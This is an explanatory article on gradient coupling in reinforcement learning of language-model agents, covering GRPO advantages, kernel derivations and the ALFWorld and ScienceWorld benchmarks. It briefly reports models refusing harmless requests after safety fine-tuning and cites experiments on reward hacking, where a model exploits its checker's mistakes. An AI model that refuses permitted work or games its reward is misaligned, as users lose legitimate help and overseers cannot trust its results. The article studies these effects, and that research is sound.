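# Gradient coupling in reinforcement learning of language models: how rewarding good actions can strengthen similar bad ones

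## Policy-gradient training and the agent tasks used to study it

Gradient coupling is a side effect of reinforcement learning in language models. In reinforcement learning, a model acts, receives a score for the result, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. Because the same parameters produce all of the model's actions, an update that strengthens a good action in one situation can also strengthen a bad action in a similar one. Liu and colleagues (2025), who named the effect, describe an example from a simulated household. An agent that has learned to heat an apple in the microwave carries the apple to the microwave even when told to cool it in the fridge.

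The agent carries an apple to the microwave when the task is to cool it, even though one would expect training that rewards success and penalises failure to make this less likely. The explanation depends on what a single training step changes.

### The policy-gradient update

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far it computes a vector, the hidden state, and from the hidden state a number for every token in its vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

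$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

Here $x$ is the text so far, $y$ is a candidate for the next token, $z$ is the logits and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. In reinforcement learning, $\pi_\theta$ is called a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability. The probability of a longer output is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of their log-probabilities, which is easier to work with.

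An agent also interacts with an environment. *Explorer-Zero* (2026), a paper on self-play for long tasks, describes the usual set-up. The agent takes an action, the environment returns an observation, and this repeats until the attempt ends. The full record of one attempt is called a trajectory, written $\tau$. A checking program then assigns the completed trajectory a reward of 1 or 0. This outcome reward depends only on the final result, and every step of the trajectory receives the same reward.

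Training should raise the expected reward. Nobody can differentiate through a household simulator or a checking program, but the policy's own log-probabilities do have a gradient, and that turns out to be enough. Because $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$, the gradient of the expected reward equals the average, over trajectories drawn from the policy, of the reward times the gradient of the log-probability. So one samples some trajectories and takes a step:

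$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_i A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i)$$

The step size is $\eta$, and only the tokens that the model wrote count towards $\log \pi_\theta(\tau_i)$. The advantage $A_i$ replaces the raw reward and measures how much better trajectory $i$ did than some baseline. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the sampled trajectory makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its average. It also means that the sign of the advantage depends on whether the trajectory did better or worse than the baseline. A positive advantage moves the parameters along the gradient of the log-probability, which is the direction that makes the trajectory more likely, and a negative advantage moves them in the opposite direction.

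Suppose an agent has three possible actions, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the second earns a positive advantage. The gradient of its log-probability with respect to the three logits is (−0.6, +0.7, −0.1), so the update raises the second logit and lowers the other two, the first more than the third. Actions under one prompt compete because their probabilities must sum to one, but the softmax creates no such competition between actions under different prompts. Since the same parameters $\theta$ produce the probabilities for every prompt, rewarding "go to the microwave" in a heating task can also raise the probability of "go to the microwave" in a cooling task.

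### GRPO and its advantage

Most of the work on coupling in agents uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which came out of DeepSeek's research on mathematical reasoning in 2024. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the de facto algorithm for training against automatic checkers. Its attraction is economy. Older methods train a second model to estimate how well the agent should expect to do, and use that estimate as the baseline. GRPO instead lets the policy attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts with each other. Lei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *State2State*, a study of agents that first practise reaching arbitrary states of their environment, write the advantage of attempt $i$ in a group of $G$ as

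$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}$$

If two attempts succeed in a group of eight, the size that both they and Liu and colleagues use, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. (Code that divides by seven instead of eight inside the standard deviation gives 1.62 and −0.54.) The eight advantages sum to zero, but each success has three times the weight of each failure. With one success, that success gets +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. With seven successes, the one failure gets −2.65 and each success gets +0.38. So on a task the agent seldom solves, each success pushes the parameters much harder than each failure does.

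If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing. Lei and colleagues discard such groups and sample new ones until the batch is full. GRPO also has a clipping rule that discourages large changes to a token's probability in any one round of updates.

The most important feature of GRPO for long tasks is that it gives the whole trajectory a single advantage. In the example above, each token in a successful attempt gets +1.73, whether it belonged to the decisive action or to a detour.

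### ALFWorld and ScienceWorld

Most of the evidence on agents comes from two text simulations. Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) built the first, *ALFWorld*, on top of an existing three-dimensional household simulator. The agent reads a short description of a room and types commands such as "open drawer 5" or "take cloth 1 from countertop 1", and the environment replies with a templated sentence. If a command fails or changes nothing, the reply is only "Nothing happens". In the original study, agents trained by imitation tended to repeat the failed command.

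There are six types of task: putting an object somewhere, examining one under a lamp, cleaning one and putting it away, heating one and putting it away, cooling one and putting it away, and putting away two of the same kind. The training set has 3,553 tasks, of which 459 involve heating and 533 cooling. In both heating and cooling tasks, the agent must find the object, pick it up, carry it to an appliance, use the appliance, and take the object to its destination. One template for heating tasks is "put a hot {object} in {place}", and the matching cooling template replaces "hot" with "cool". An agent that takes an apple to the microwave when it should be cooling it has done the earlier steps correctly but chosen the wrong appliance.

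One sample walkthrough shows how the outcome reward treats intermediate steps. The agent's task is to put a clean cloth in the bathtub. It goes to drawer 5, opens it, finds a candle and closes it. It then goes to the countertop, takes a cloth, washes it at the sink and puts it in the bathtub. Looking in the drawer was reasonable, since the cloth might have been there, but it contributed nothing, and closing the drawer was unnecessary. Under GRPO, all of these actions would share the advantage of the successful run. A flawed action in the strict sense, meaning one that lowers the chance of completing the task, also receives a positive advantage in the trajectories that succeed despite it.

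The second environment, *ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022), is larger. It has 30 kinds of experiment across 10 topics from the elementary-school science curriculum, including melting a substance, growing a plant and testing whether a fork conducts electricity. To test the fork, the agent has to find it in the kitchen, carry it to a workshop, wire it into a circuit with a battery and a light bulb, see whether the bulb lights, and put the fork in a blue or a green box depending on the result. There are 25 types of action and about 200,000 combinations of action and object at each step, though few of these combinations make sense.

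ScienceWorld awards points for completing subgoals, up to a full score of 100. Lei and colleagues instead train with a reward of 1 for a run that earns all 100 points and 0 for any other run. An agent that wires the circuit correctly but never sorts the fork therefore gets the same reward as one that never leaves the first room. ALFWorld's original reward is already either 1 or 0.

Small models now do well in ALFWorld and moderately well in ScienceWorld. When Shridhar and colleagues tried reinforcement learning in ALFWorld, their agent had to learn to spell out commands from scratch and made no real progress, so they trained it to imitate an expert instead. Pretrained language models can already spell out commands. Lei and colleagues' plain reinforcement-learning baseline raised the success rate of Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, from 34% to 86% in ALFWorld and from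 24% to 50% in ScienceWorld.

At each step the agent gets a new prompt containing the task, the last few observations and actions, the current observation, and guidance on what it may do next. In ALFWorld this guidance is a list of the commands the simulator will currently accept. For ScienceWorld, Lei and colleagues give general action templates instead. The agent reasons briefly and then names one action. Most of the prompt stays the same from one step to the next. For example, one ALFWorld room has 21 drawers, and an agent searching them in turn sees prompts that differ in a drawer number, a line of history and perhaps an object. Yet the right action can change completely between two of those prompts, for instance when the agent finds the object it is looking for.

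Single-answer mathematics, where GRPO began, is quite different. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a set-up in which the model reads a question, writes out its reasoning and puts a final answer in a box. A program then gives 1 if the answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. Each attempt consists of one prompt and one response. All the attempts in a group answer the same question, and the next question in the batch may have little in common with it.

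Agent batches can also contain far more prompts than mathematics batches. Liu and colleagues train on 16 tasks at a time, with eight attempts at each and at most 30 steps per attempt. A batch can therefore contain up to 3,840 steps, each with its own prompt. Many of these prompts are nearly identical, and some of them call for opposite actions. A mathematics batch with the same number of tasks and attempts has 128 responses to 16 prompts. Liu and colleagues' case for studying coupling in agents is that the more similarly the model represents two situations, the more an update on one should affect the other. Coupling can also occur in mathematics, but there are fewer near-identical prompts with different right answers.

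### Three levels of test

Rewarding an action in one situation could harm the agent's behaviour in another, so it is important to test the agent on tasks it never practised. Liu and colleagues therefore sort their test tasks into three levels, following earlier work on agent training. L0 tasks were seen in training. L1 tasks are unseen but of a seen type, such as heating an object the agent never had to heat before. L2 tasks are of an unseen type. For example, cooling an object would be an L2 task if training had included no cooling tasks.

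The drop comes mostly at the last level in ALFWorld and more evenly in ScienceWorld. After supervised practice on example trajectories and then GRPO, Liu and colleagues' smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, succeeded as follows:

| Environment | L0 | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 86.7% | 85.9% | 69.7% |
| ScienceWorld | 59.4% | 50.0% | 37.5% |

A gap of this kind does not prove coupling, since new types of task may be harder or need knowledge the agent lacks. L2 is still informative because the agent never attempts L2 tasks during training, so a wrong step in one never directly receives a negative advantage. Reinforcement learning can change that step's probability only through updates on other tasks.

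These levels differ from the "seen" and "unseen" test sets that Shridhar and colleagues provide with ALFWorld. The unseen set puts the agent in new rooms with new layouts but keeps the same six types of task, so it is closer to L1 than to L2. A high score on it does not show how well the agent would do on a new type of task.

### The name and the two texts

Gradient coupling is the effect that an update computed from one sample has on the probability of another, through the parameters they share. A sample is a prompt together with the model's output for it. The effect can be positive or negative, and its size depends on the inner product of the two samples' log-probability gradients, known as the kernel. The agent needs coupling to apply what it learns from one apple to the next, and coupling between two good actions speeds up learning. Coupling becomes a problem when a good action and a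 flawed one have similar gradients.

Liu and colleagues introduced the name "gradient coupling" in September 2025, in a preprint that exists in two substantially different texts with different experiments. *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL* addresses the concern that outcome rewards mistakenly credit flawed steps. It argues that these rewards penalise such steps on average, and uses coupling to explain why agents keep taking them. *Gradient Coupling: The Hidden Barrier to Generalization in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* starts with agents' failures on unfamiliar tasks and attributes them mainly to interference between similar states. Both texts propose training the model to tell good actions from bad ones as well as to act. They share one preprint record, so a citation of "Liu et al." may refer to either. The success rates in the table above come from the text on reward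 miscalibration.

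## How an update on one sample changes the probability of another

Take one training step on a single sample: the output $y$ under the prompt $x$, with advantage $A$. The parameters move by $\eta A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. If the step is small, the log-probability of any other sample, $y'$ under $x'$, changes almost linearly with the parameters. Its change is therefore the inner product of its own gradient with that movement (multiply matching entries, then add them up):

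$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x') \approx \eta\, A\, K\big((x',y'),(x,y)\big)$$

$$K\big((x',y'),(x,y)\big) = g(x',y')^\top g(x,y), \qquad \text{where } g(x,y) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

This $K$ is the kernel. When it is positive, rewarding one sample raises the log-probability of the other, and penalising one lowers it. When it is negative, these effects reverse, and when the two gradients are at right angles, the other sample's log-probability doesn't change. The kernel of a sample with itself is the squared length of its gradient, which cannot be negative, so a step on a rewarded sample alone always raises that sample's log-probability. The kernel is also symmetric, so a given reward on either sample changes the log-probability of the other by the same amount. The changes in probability can still differ a lot, because adding 0.05 to a log-probability takes an action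 from 0.40 to 0.42 but only from 0.0100 to 0.0105.

A language model has billions of parameters, so the inner product of two gradients is hard to interpret on its own, but the model's last layer is simple enough to work out by hand.

### The output layer

The model computes its logits by multiplying the hidden state $h$ by a matrix $W$ that has one row for each token in the vocabulary, so $z = Wh$. Write $p$ for the vector of predicted probabilities and $e_y$ for the one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the place of token $y$ and 0 everywhere else. The gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ with respect to the logits is $e_y - p$, the prediction error. The vector (−0.6, +0.7, −0.1) in the earlier example of three actions was one of these. The gradient with respect to $W$ is the prediction error times the hidden state, $(e_y - p)\,h^\top$, and the inner product of two such matrices splits into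 two factors:

$$K_W = \langle h', h \rangle \cdot \langle e_{y'} - p',\ e_y - p \rangle$$

Here $h'$ and $p'$ belong to the other prompt. If the model represents the two prompts in nearly the same way, the hidden-state factor is large and positive. The sign of the product then depends on the prediction errors, which are determined by the tokens in the two samples and the probabilities the model assigned to them.

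A token that the model gave a probability near 1 has almost no prediction error. The squared length of the error is at most 0.0002 at a probability of 0.99 and at least 0.98 at a probability of 0.01. An update on an unlikely token therefore changes the probabilities of other samples far more than an update on a likely one. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) identifies the same two factors for agents that call a search tool: a wrong response harms a correct one more when their hidden states are more similar and when the model gave the wrong response a low probability.

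### Microwave, fridge or sink

In a simple example, two states differ only in whether the agent must heat an apple or cool it. In both states, the agent names an appliance by choosing one of three single tokens, "microwave", "fridge" and "sink", with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The model's hidden states for the two tasks each have length 1, and their inner product is 0.9. Training rewards "microwave" in the heating state.

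The prediction error for "microwave" is (0.6, −0.3, −0.3). In the cooling state the same word has the same error, and the inner product of the two is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.54. The error for "fridge" is (−0.4, 0.7, −0.3), which gives −0.24 − 0.21 + 0.09 = −0.36, and "sink" gives the same. With $\eta A = 0.1$, the cooling state changes as follows:

| Action in the cooling state | Kernel with "microwave" in the heating state | Probability before | Probability after |
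|---|---|---|---|
| microwave | 0.9 × 0.54 = 0.486 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| fridge | 0.9 × −0.36 = −0.324 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| sink | 0.9 × −0.36 = −0.324 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

The update makes the wrong appliance more likely in the cooling state and the right one less likely, although the agent has not acted in that state. "Microwave" gains nearly as much probability there as in the heating state, where it also rises to about 0.42. After ten such steps, with the same $\eta A$ and fixed hidden states, the probability of "microwave" is 0.59 in the heating state and 0.57 in the cooling state.

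For any token that appears in two contexts, the product of the prediction errors is at least $(1 - p_y)(1 - p'_y)$, so it cannot be negative. If the hidden states have a positive inner product, rewarding the token in one context raises its probability in the other, at least through the output layer.

Rewarding one token usually makes other tokens less likely, but two unlikely alternatives to the same favourite can rise together. The product of errors for two different tokens is $-p_{y'} - p'_y + \sum_v p_v p'_v$, and the last term is large when both contexts favour the same third token. With the earlier probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, rewarding the second action lowers the logits of the other two, but the first action's logit falls so much more that the third action's probability rises slightly (its kernel with the second is +0.06 when the hidden states have length 1).

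### Commands of several tokens

Real commands have several tokens, and agents usually write some reasoning before them. The log-probability of a longer output is a sum over its tokens, so the kernel becomes a sum over all pairs of tokens, one from each output. Li, Im and Li (2026), in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, a study of unstable agent training, give the full expression. Writing $q_k$ for the prediction error at token $k$ of one output, $q'_{k'}$ for the error at token $k'$ of the other, and $h_k$ and $h'_{k'}$ for the hidden states behind them, it is

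$$K = \sum_{k,\,k'} \langle q_k, q'_{k'} \rangle \langle h_k, h'_{k'} \rangle \;+\; \sum_{k,\,k'} \big\langle J_k^\top W^\top q_k,\ J_{k'}'^\top W^\top q'_{k'} \big\rangle$$

The sum on the left is the output layer again. The sum on the right belongs to the rest of the network.

The output-layer sum shows how rewarding one command can strengthen a different one. Suppose "open fridge 1" earns a reward in one state, and "examine fridge 1" is a wasted step in a very similar state. Each word is one token. The agent gives the verbs "open", "examine" and "close" probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. After any of these verbs, it gives "fridge", "cabinet" and "drawer" probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. After "fridge", it gives "1" a probability of 1, because there is only one fridge. The hidden states at matching positions in the two commands have an inner product of 0.9.

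- The verbs differ, and their errors multiply to −0.36.
- The word "fridge" is the same in both. Its error of 0.7 on "fridge", −0.4 on "cabinet" and −0.3 on "drawer" multiplies with itself to 0.74.
- The number contributes nothing, since the agent was certain of it.
- Pairs from different positions, such as "open" with "fridge", also contribute nothing, because the agent gives no verb any probability where it expects an object, and the reverse.

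The total is 0.9 × (−0.36 + 0.74) = 0.342. At $\eta A = 0.1$, the agent becomes about 3% less likely to begin with "examine" but nearly 7% more likely to continue it with "fridge". The whole command "examine fridge 1" therefore becomes about 3.5% more likely.

The effect depends largely on where the agent was uncertain. If it had been sure of "fridge" after either verb, the 0.74 would have been zero, and rewarding "open fridge 1" would have lowered the probability of "examine fridge 1". Shared wording spreads a reward only through words the agent might not have chosen. Reasoning text contains many such words, and two steps with 100 tokens of reasoning each have 10,000 token pairs between them. In *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) attribute the similarity between agent samples mainly to overlapping action sequences and shared structure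 in the reasoning.

### The rest of the network

The second sum in the formula covers every parameter outside $W$. The vector $W^\top q_k$ is the direction the hidden state would have to move to make the sampled token more likely. It equals that token's row of $W$ minus the average of all rows, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. The Jacobian $J_k$ describes how the hidden state changes with each parameter outside $W$. The term is positive when the same parameter changes would make both tokens more likely.

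This part of the kernel can behave differently from the output layer's part. Similar changes to the hidden state raise the probabilities of two words with similar rows in $W$, perhaps "take" and "grab". An update to the rest of the network can therefore raise both probabilities while the update to the output layer pushes them apart. Similar hidden states do not guarantee a positive value for this part of the kernel, because it also depends on the Jacobians.

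This affects how far one can trust explanations that mention only hidden states. Liu and colleagues explain coupling with the output-layer sum alone. They take that sum from *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025), where it pairs a correct and an incorrect response to the same prompt. It can also be used across prompts, because the derivation does not require the prompts to match. Leaving out the second sum is harder to justify, because most of a model's parameters lie outside $W$. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a small transformer to multiply single digits. In that model, 13% of the kernel entries between a wrong answer under one prompt and the same wrong answer under another were negative. Rewarding an answer under one prompt can therefore lower the probability of the same answer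 under another, though it is not clear from this figure which part of the kernel is responsible.

### A whole batch

A real update adds up many samples, and to first order their effects on any one sample add up too:

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x') \approx \eta \sum_i A_i\, K\big((x',y'),(x_i,y_i)\big)$$

In agent training, each step of each trajectory adds a term to this sum, with its own prompt and its trajectory's advantage. For a step in one of Liu and colleagues' batches, the sum can have 3,840 terms, of which one is the step's own and the rest are spillover from other steps. The size of the spillover depends on how much the terms reinforce or cancel each other. *SALT* (2026) reports that the gradients of GRPO samples concentrate in a few directions and cancel strongly.

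Li, Pandey and Chen put the sum into a compact form. They consider the expected reward averaged over $N$ prompts, and a model that follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. Then

$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x') = \frac{1}{N} \sum_x \mathrm{Cov}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \Big[ r(x,y),\ K\big((x',y'),(x,y)\big) \Big]$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward. The proof is short. Prompt $x$ contributes the average of reward times kernel over the model's outputs. The average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over those outputs is zero, because probabilities always sum to one, so the average kernel is zero as well. Subtracting the average reward times the average kernel therefore changes nothing, and the result is by definition a covariance.

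A prompt raises the probability of a distant action if the model's rewarded outputs under that prompt tend to have higher kernel values with that action than its other outputs do. If every attempt at a prompt earns the same reward, the covariance between reward and kernel value is zero and the prompt has no influence, which matches the zero advantages GRPO assigns to such groups. For a group of $G$ attempts, ignoring clipping, GRPO's advantages produce an influence of $G$ times the sample covariance divided by the standard deviation of the rewards.

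The covariance also explains how penalising an action in one state can make a different action more likely in another. Suppose that in the heating state "microwave" earns a reward of 1 and the other appliances earn 0. The average reward is 0.4, so "microwave" has an advantage of 0.6 and the others −0.4. The agent says "microwave" 40% of the time, so those samples contribute 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.486 = 0.117 to the rise of "microwave" in the cooling state. "Fridge" and "sink" each contribute 0.3 × (−0.4) × (−0.324) = 0.039, which is positive because the advantage and the kernel are both negative. The total is 0.194, and two fifths of it comes from penalising "fridge" and "sink" in the heating state.

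Other tasks in the batch can counteract this effect. Suppose a cleaning task has a state with the same probabilities, and its hidden state is equally similar to that of the cooling state. The cleaning task rewards "sink" and penalises "microwave", so its covariance with "microwave" in the cooling state is 0.3 × (−0.324) = −0.097. Whether a batch strengthens or weakens an action in a given state therefore depends on its mix of tasks, weighted by how similar their hidden states are to that state's.

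In the covariance formula, the term for the sample's own prompt would be there under any policy, but the other terms exist only because prompts share parameters. If every prompt had its own parameters, no parameter would have a nonzero gradient for more than one prompt, so the kernel between different prompts would be zero. Li, Pandey and Chen use such a model as the control in experiments on reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit its checker's mistakes.

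### From supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning

This analysis began in supervised learning. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, studied how fine-tuning on one example changes a model's predictions on others. Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), gives the derivation in full. It follows all possible outputs under $x'$ at once, where the kernel above follows one of them:

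$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x') \approx \eta\, \big(I - \mathbf{1}\,p'^\top\big)\, \mathbf{K}(x',x)\, (e_y - p)$$

The right factor is the prediction error on the training example, which drives the update. The matrix $\mathbf{K}(x',x)$, the product of the two prompts' logit gradients, determines how the error at $x$ changes the logits at $x'$. The left factor subtracts an average so that the probabilities still sum to one. Taking the entry for $y'$ gives the kernel used so far.

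Ren demonstrates the effect on handwritten digits. One step that teaches a small network to label an image of a 4 as "4" also raises the probability of the label "4" for an image of a 9, which looks similar, and hardly changes the predictions for an image of a 0. With more training, these effects accumulate for a while, then fade as the network learns each digit. Ren and Sutherland hypothesize that the same process may cause some hallucinations in language models. After learning the answer to question B, a model may use phrases or facts from that answer to answer question A.

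Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, extended the analysis to reinforcement learning, where the main difference is that the model generates its own training examples and the reward weights each one. Tomihari splits the kernel into the same two parts as Li, Im and Li. For the output-layer part, Tomihari proves that if all hidden states have non-negative inner products, an update on a sampled token changes the log-probability of that token more than that of any other token, in every context. Rewarding a token therefore makes it more likely in all contexts, including those where it is wrong.

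The assumption looks reasonable for the models that Tomihari measured. Across 500 general instructions, pairs of hidden states had an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, two small open models. Even the lowest values, 0.25 and 0.04, were positive, although the instructions were unrelated, unlike two steps in the same kitchen. The Qwen values varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.32, so spillover through the output layer is smaller between some prompts than others, but it never reverses sign for the same token.

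Tomihari uses this to explain why reinforcement learning makes a model's outputs less varied. The model tends to sample outputs that already have high probability, and rewarding them makes them more likely across contexts. When Tomihari trained Pythia-2.8B with GRPO, the distribution of the model's first words grew steadily more concentrated. Entropy, a measure of spread, was lower after training on the high-reward part of the data (1.5) than after training on the low-reward part (2.4).

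If the output layer treats contexts so much alike, the model must learn to tell them apart mainly through the other part of the kernel. That part contains $W$, which Tomihari found moved towards its final value faster than any other group of parameters. Training $W$ alone for one epoch barely improved the reward, but ordinary training afterwards improved it faster than usual. Both findings fit this account, but neither isolates the part of the kernel responsible.

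### How far the approximation holds

This analysis assumes small steps. In the appliance example, the formula gives "microwave" a probability of 0.4199 in the cooling state, and an exact calculation gives 0.4196. With a step twenty times larger, the formula gives an impossible probability of 1.06, while the exact value is 0.77. The error grows with the square of the step size. Tomihari considers it negligible because reinforcement learning of language models uses small learning rates and usually limits the size of the gradient. Ren agrees for single steps and short stretches of training, but accepts that the terms the formula omits can matter over a long run.

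The formulas assume plain gradient descent, but language models are mostly trained with Adam. Adam keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and of its square, and uses both to scale that parameter's update. Parameters with small gradients therefore count for more in the inner product than they do in the kernel, and samples from earlier batches still affect the current step. Li, Pandey and Chen note that their identity does not hold as written under Adam. Prompts that share no parameters still do not affect each other, because Adam updates each parameter separately. That would change if training capped the length of the whole gradient, since a large gradient on one prompt would then shrink the step on every other prompt.

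The kernel also changes as the model learns, so a value computed now may not predict later training. How much it changes seems to depend on the setting. In Ren's digit experiment, the kernel's size changed considerably, but after an unsettled start the ranking of which digits influenced which stayed fairly steady. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2025), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, show that fine-tuning behaves like learning with a fixed kernel when a penalty keeps the parameters close to their starting values. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026), which studies training with automatic checkers, treats the log-probability gradients as locally stable and bounds the resulting error by how far the parameters have moved.

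Training runs may be harder to predict for agents. Li, Im and Li attribute repeated surges of randomness in agent training to hidden states that become more alike as the policy converges and less alike as it spreads out. If they are right, the kernel between two steps rises and falls over a run. The formulas would still describe each update well enough, but nobody could calculate the combined effect of a run's updates from the kernel at its start.

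### Coupling and generalisation

An agent with no coupling would be a lookup table. It would have to learn separately to heat an apple, a potato and a mug, and practice on the training tasks would not improve it on new ones. Any gain on a task the agent never practised is therefore spillover from updates on other tasks.

*TraPO* (2025), a method for training on questions of which only some have known answers, explicitly assumes a positive kernel between correct answers to similar questions. It also assumes that the gradients of correct and incorrect answers are nearly at right angles, so that learning the former does not encourage the latter. The appliance example shows how the second assumption can fail. "Microwave" is correct in the heating state and incorrect in the cooling state, yet the output-layer kernel between the two cases is 0.486. The kernel's definition does not include reward,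 so its value would be the same if "microwave" were also correct for cooling.

Safety training shows both effects clearly. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. This was supervised training, but the kernel works the same way as in reinforcement learning. The two larger models then refused more than 90% of unseen harmful requests, and the smallest refused more than 75%. The models also refused over 20% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, such as "How to kill a python process". The kernel between harmful requests and these harmless ones stayed high and nearly constant throughout training, so each update towards refusing a harmful request also made the model more likely to refuse the harmless ones.

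## When spillover outweighs the penalty on a flawed action

Supervised training on refusals doesn't penalize refusing a harmless request, so nothing directly opposes the spillover. In reinforcement learning, flawed actions make an agent fail more often, and failures get negative advantages. Several studies still report flaws that survive in trained agents, though one would expect these penalties to make flawed actions rarer even if rewards elsewhere push them up.

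### Repetition in trained agents

*RLVMR* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that training on final success alone often reinforces flawed or inefficient reasoning. Its method adds rewards for planning, exploring and reflecting, which significantly reduced redundant actions in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. *Gradient Coupling* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent trained only to put one object on a table. When the task is to move two objects, it picks up the first and goes straight to the table.

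The "echo trap" is repetition in an agent's reasoning rather than in its actions. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen models on a gambling task, two grid puzzles and a simulated web shop. On the gambling task, the models at first reasoned in varied ways about what each option might pay, then fell into one fixed wording. Performance on the gambling task and the puzzles improved and then collapsed, often after the rewards within a group had stopped varying. This happened under both GRPO and PPO, an older algorithm that trains a separate model to estimate the baseline. The study shows that agents can repeat phrases from one attempt to the next, but not how often they repeat a step within an attempt.

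Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) offer a rival explanation for such templates in *RAGEN-2*. They found that an agent's reasoning can look varied on any one input while hardly depending on the input. They sorted prompts into six groups by how much the rewards varied between attempts. Where rewards varied little, the gradient from the task was weak. The gradient from regularisation, the terms that keep the policy close to its starting point and its outputs varied, was about the same size in every group. They conclude that regularisation gradually erases the differences between inputs when the task signal is weak. Training only on prompts with high reward variance raised task success and made the reasoning depend more on the input.

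The two explanations differ because spillover doesn't require regularisation, but they could reinforce each other. The output-layer kernel becomes large when reasoning is uncertain within each situation and similar across situations.

Repetition doesn't always grow during training. Che, Yan and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B to predict what it would observe after an action (*Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, 2026). They then measured the share of its steps in ALFWorld that belonged to a repeated cycle of observations and actions. That share fell from 24.7% before training to 3.3% after, and to 1.9% when a coin flip decided the reward. In ScienceWorld it fell only from 48.2% to between 38.9% and 46.2%. None of these rewards depended on completing the task, so penalties on failed, repetitive attempts cannot explain the drop, but the results show that GRPO need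 not make an agent more repetitive. *PaperGuide* (2026) also reports a steady fall in repeated actions for an agent that searches scientific papers, though its training method was not plain GRPO.

The question is therefore why particular flawed steps survive when the agent's own failures should discourage them.

### The expected penalty on a flawed action

The usual explanation is reward miscalibration, in which outcome rewards also credit the flawed steps in attempts that succeed anyway. Zhang and colleagues criticize training on final success for this reason. *RAGEN* also suggests that a reward for final success may not distinguish coherent reasoning from lucky trial and error. Liu and colleagues accept that individual attempts can reward a flawed step, but argue that penalties outweigh these rewards on average.

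Take a state in which the agent chooses a flawed action with probability $q$. Attempts without the flawed action succeed with probability $s$, and attempts with it succeed with probability $s - r$, so $r$ is the added risk of failure. The average success rate is $s - qr$. GRPO subtracts this average from each reward. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, the average advantage of attempts that contain the flawed action is

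$$(s - r) - (s - qr) = -r(1-q)$$

The agent takes the action with probability $q$, so its expected contribution to the update is

$$-r\,q\,(1-q)$$

This is negative whenever $r$ is positive and the agent sometimes, but not always, takes the action.

Suppose the agent takes the flawed action in 20% of attempts, and attempts succeed 50% of the time with it and 90% of the time without it. The average success rate is 82%, so a success has an advantage of 0.18 and a failure has an advantage of −0.82. GRPO rewards the flawed action in the half of its attempts that succeed, but penalises it more than four times as strongly in the half that fail. The average advantage of attempts with the flawed action is −0.32, and weighting it by how often the action occurs gives −0.064.

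Liu and colleagues call the weighted penalty the expected advantage. It is small when the flawed action is rare, largest at $q = 0.5$, and small again when the agent nearly always takes the action. The penalty on a single flawed sample instead shrinks steadily as $q$ grows, because GRPO scores each sample relative to the group average, and a common flaw lowers that average.

The same expression follows from differentiating the expected success rate, $s - qr$, with respect to the action's logit. The derivative of a softmax probability $q$ with respect to its own logit is $q(1-q)$, so the derivative of the expected success rate is $-rq(1-q)$, and an exact policy-gradient step lowers the logit in proportion. This derivation does not depend on the baseline.

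### Where the penalty is weak or misleading

The penalty depends on $r$, which may be close to zero for a wasted step. Opening a drawer twice wastes one step and causes failure only if the agent then runs out of steps. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), an ALFWorld agent trained with a form of PPO succeeded in 86.8% of its training episodes, although 38.7% of its steps repeated an action it had already taken in the same episode.

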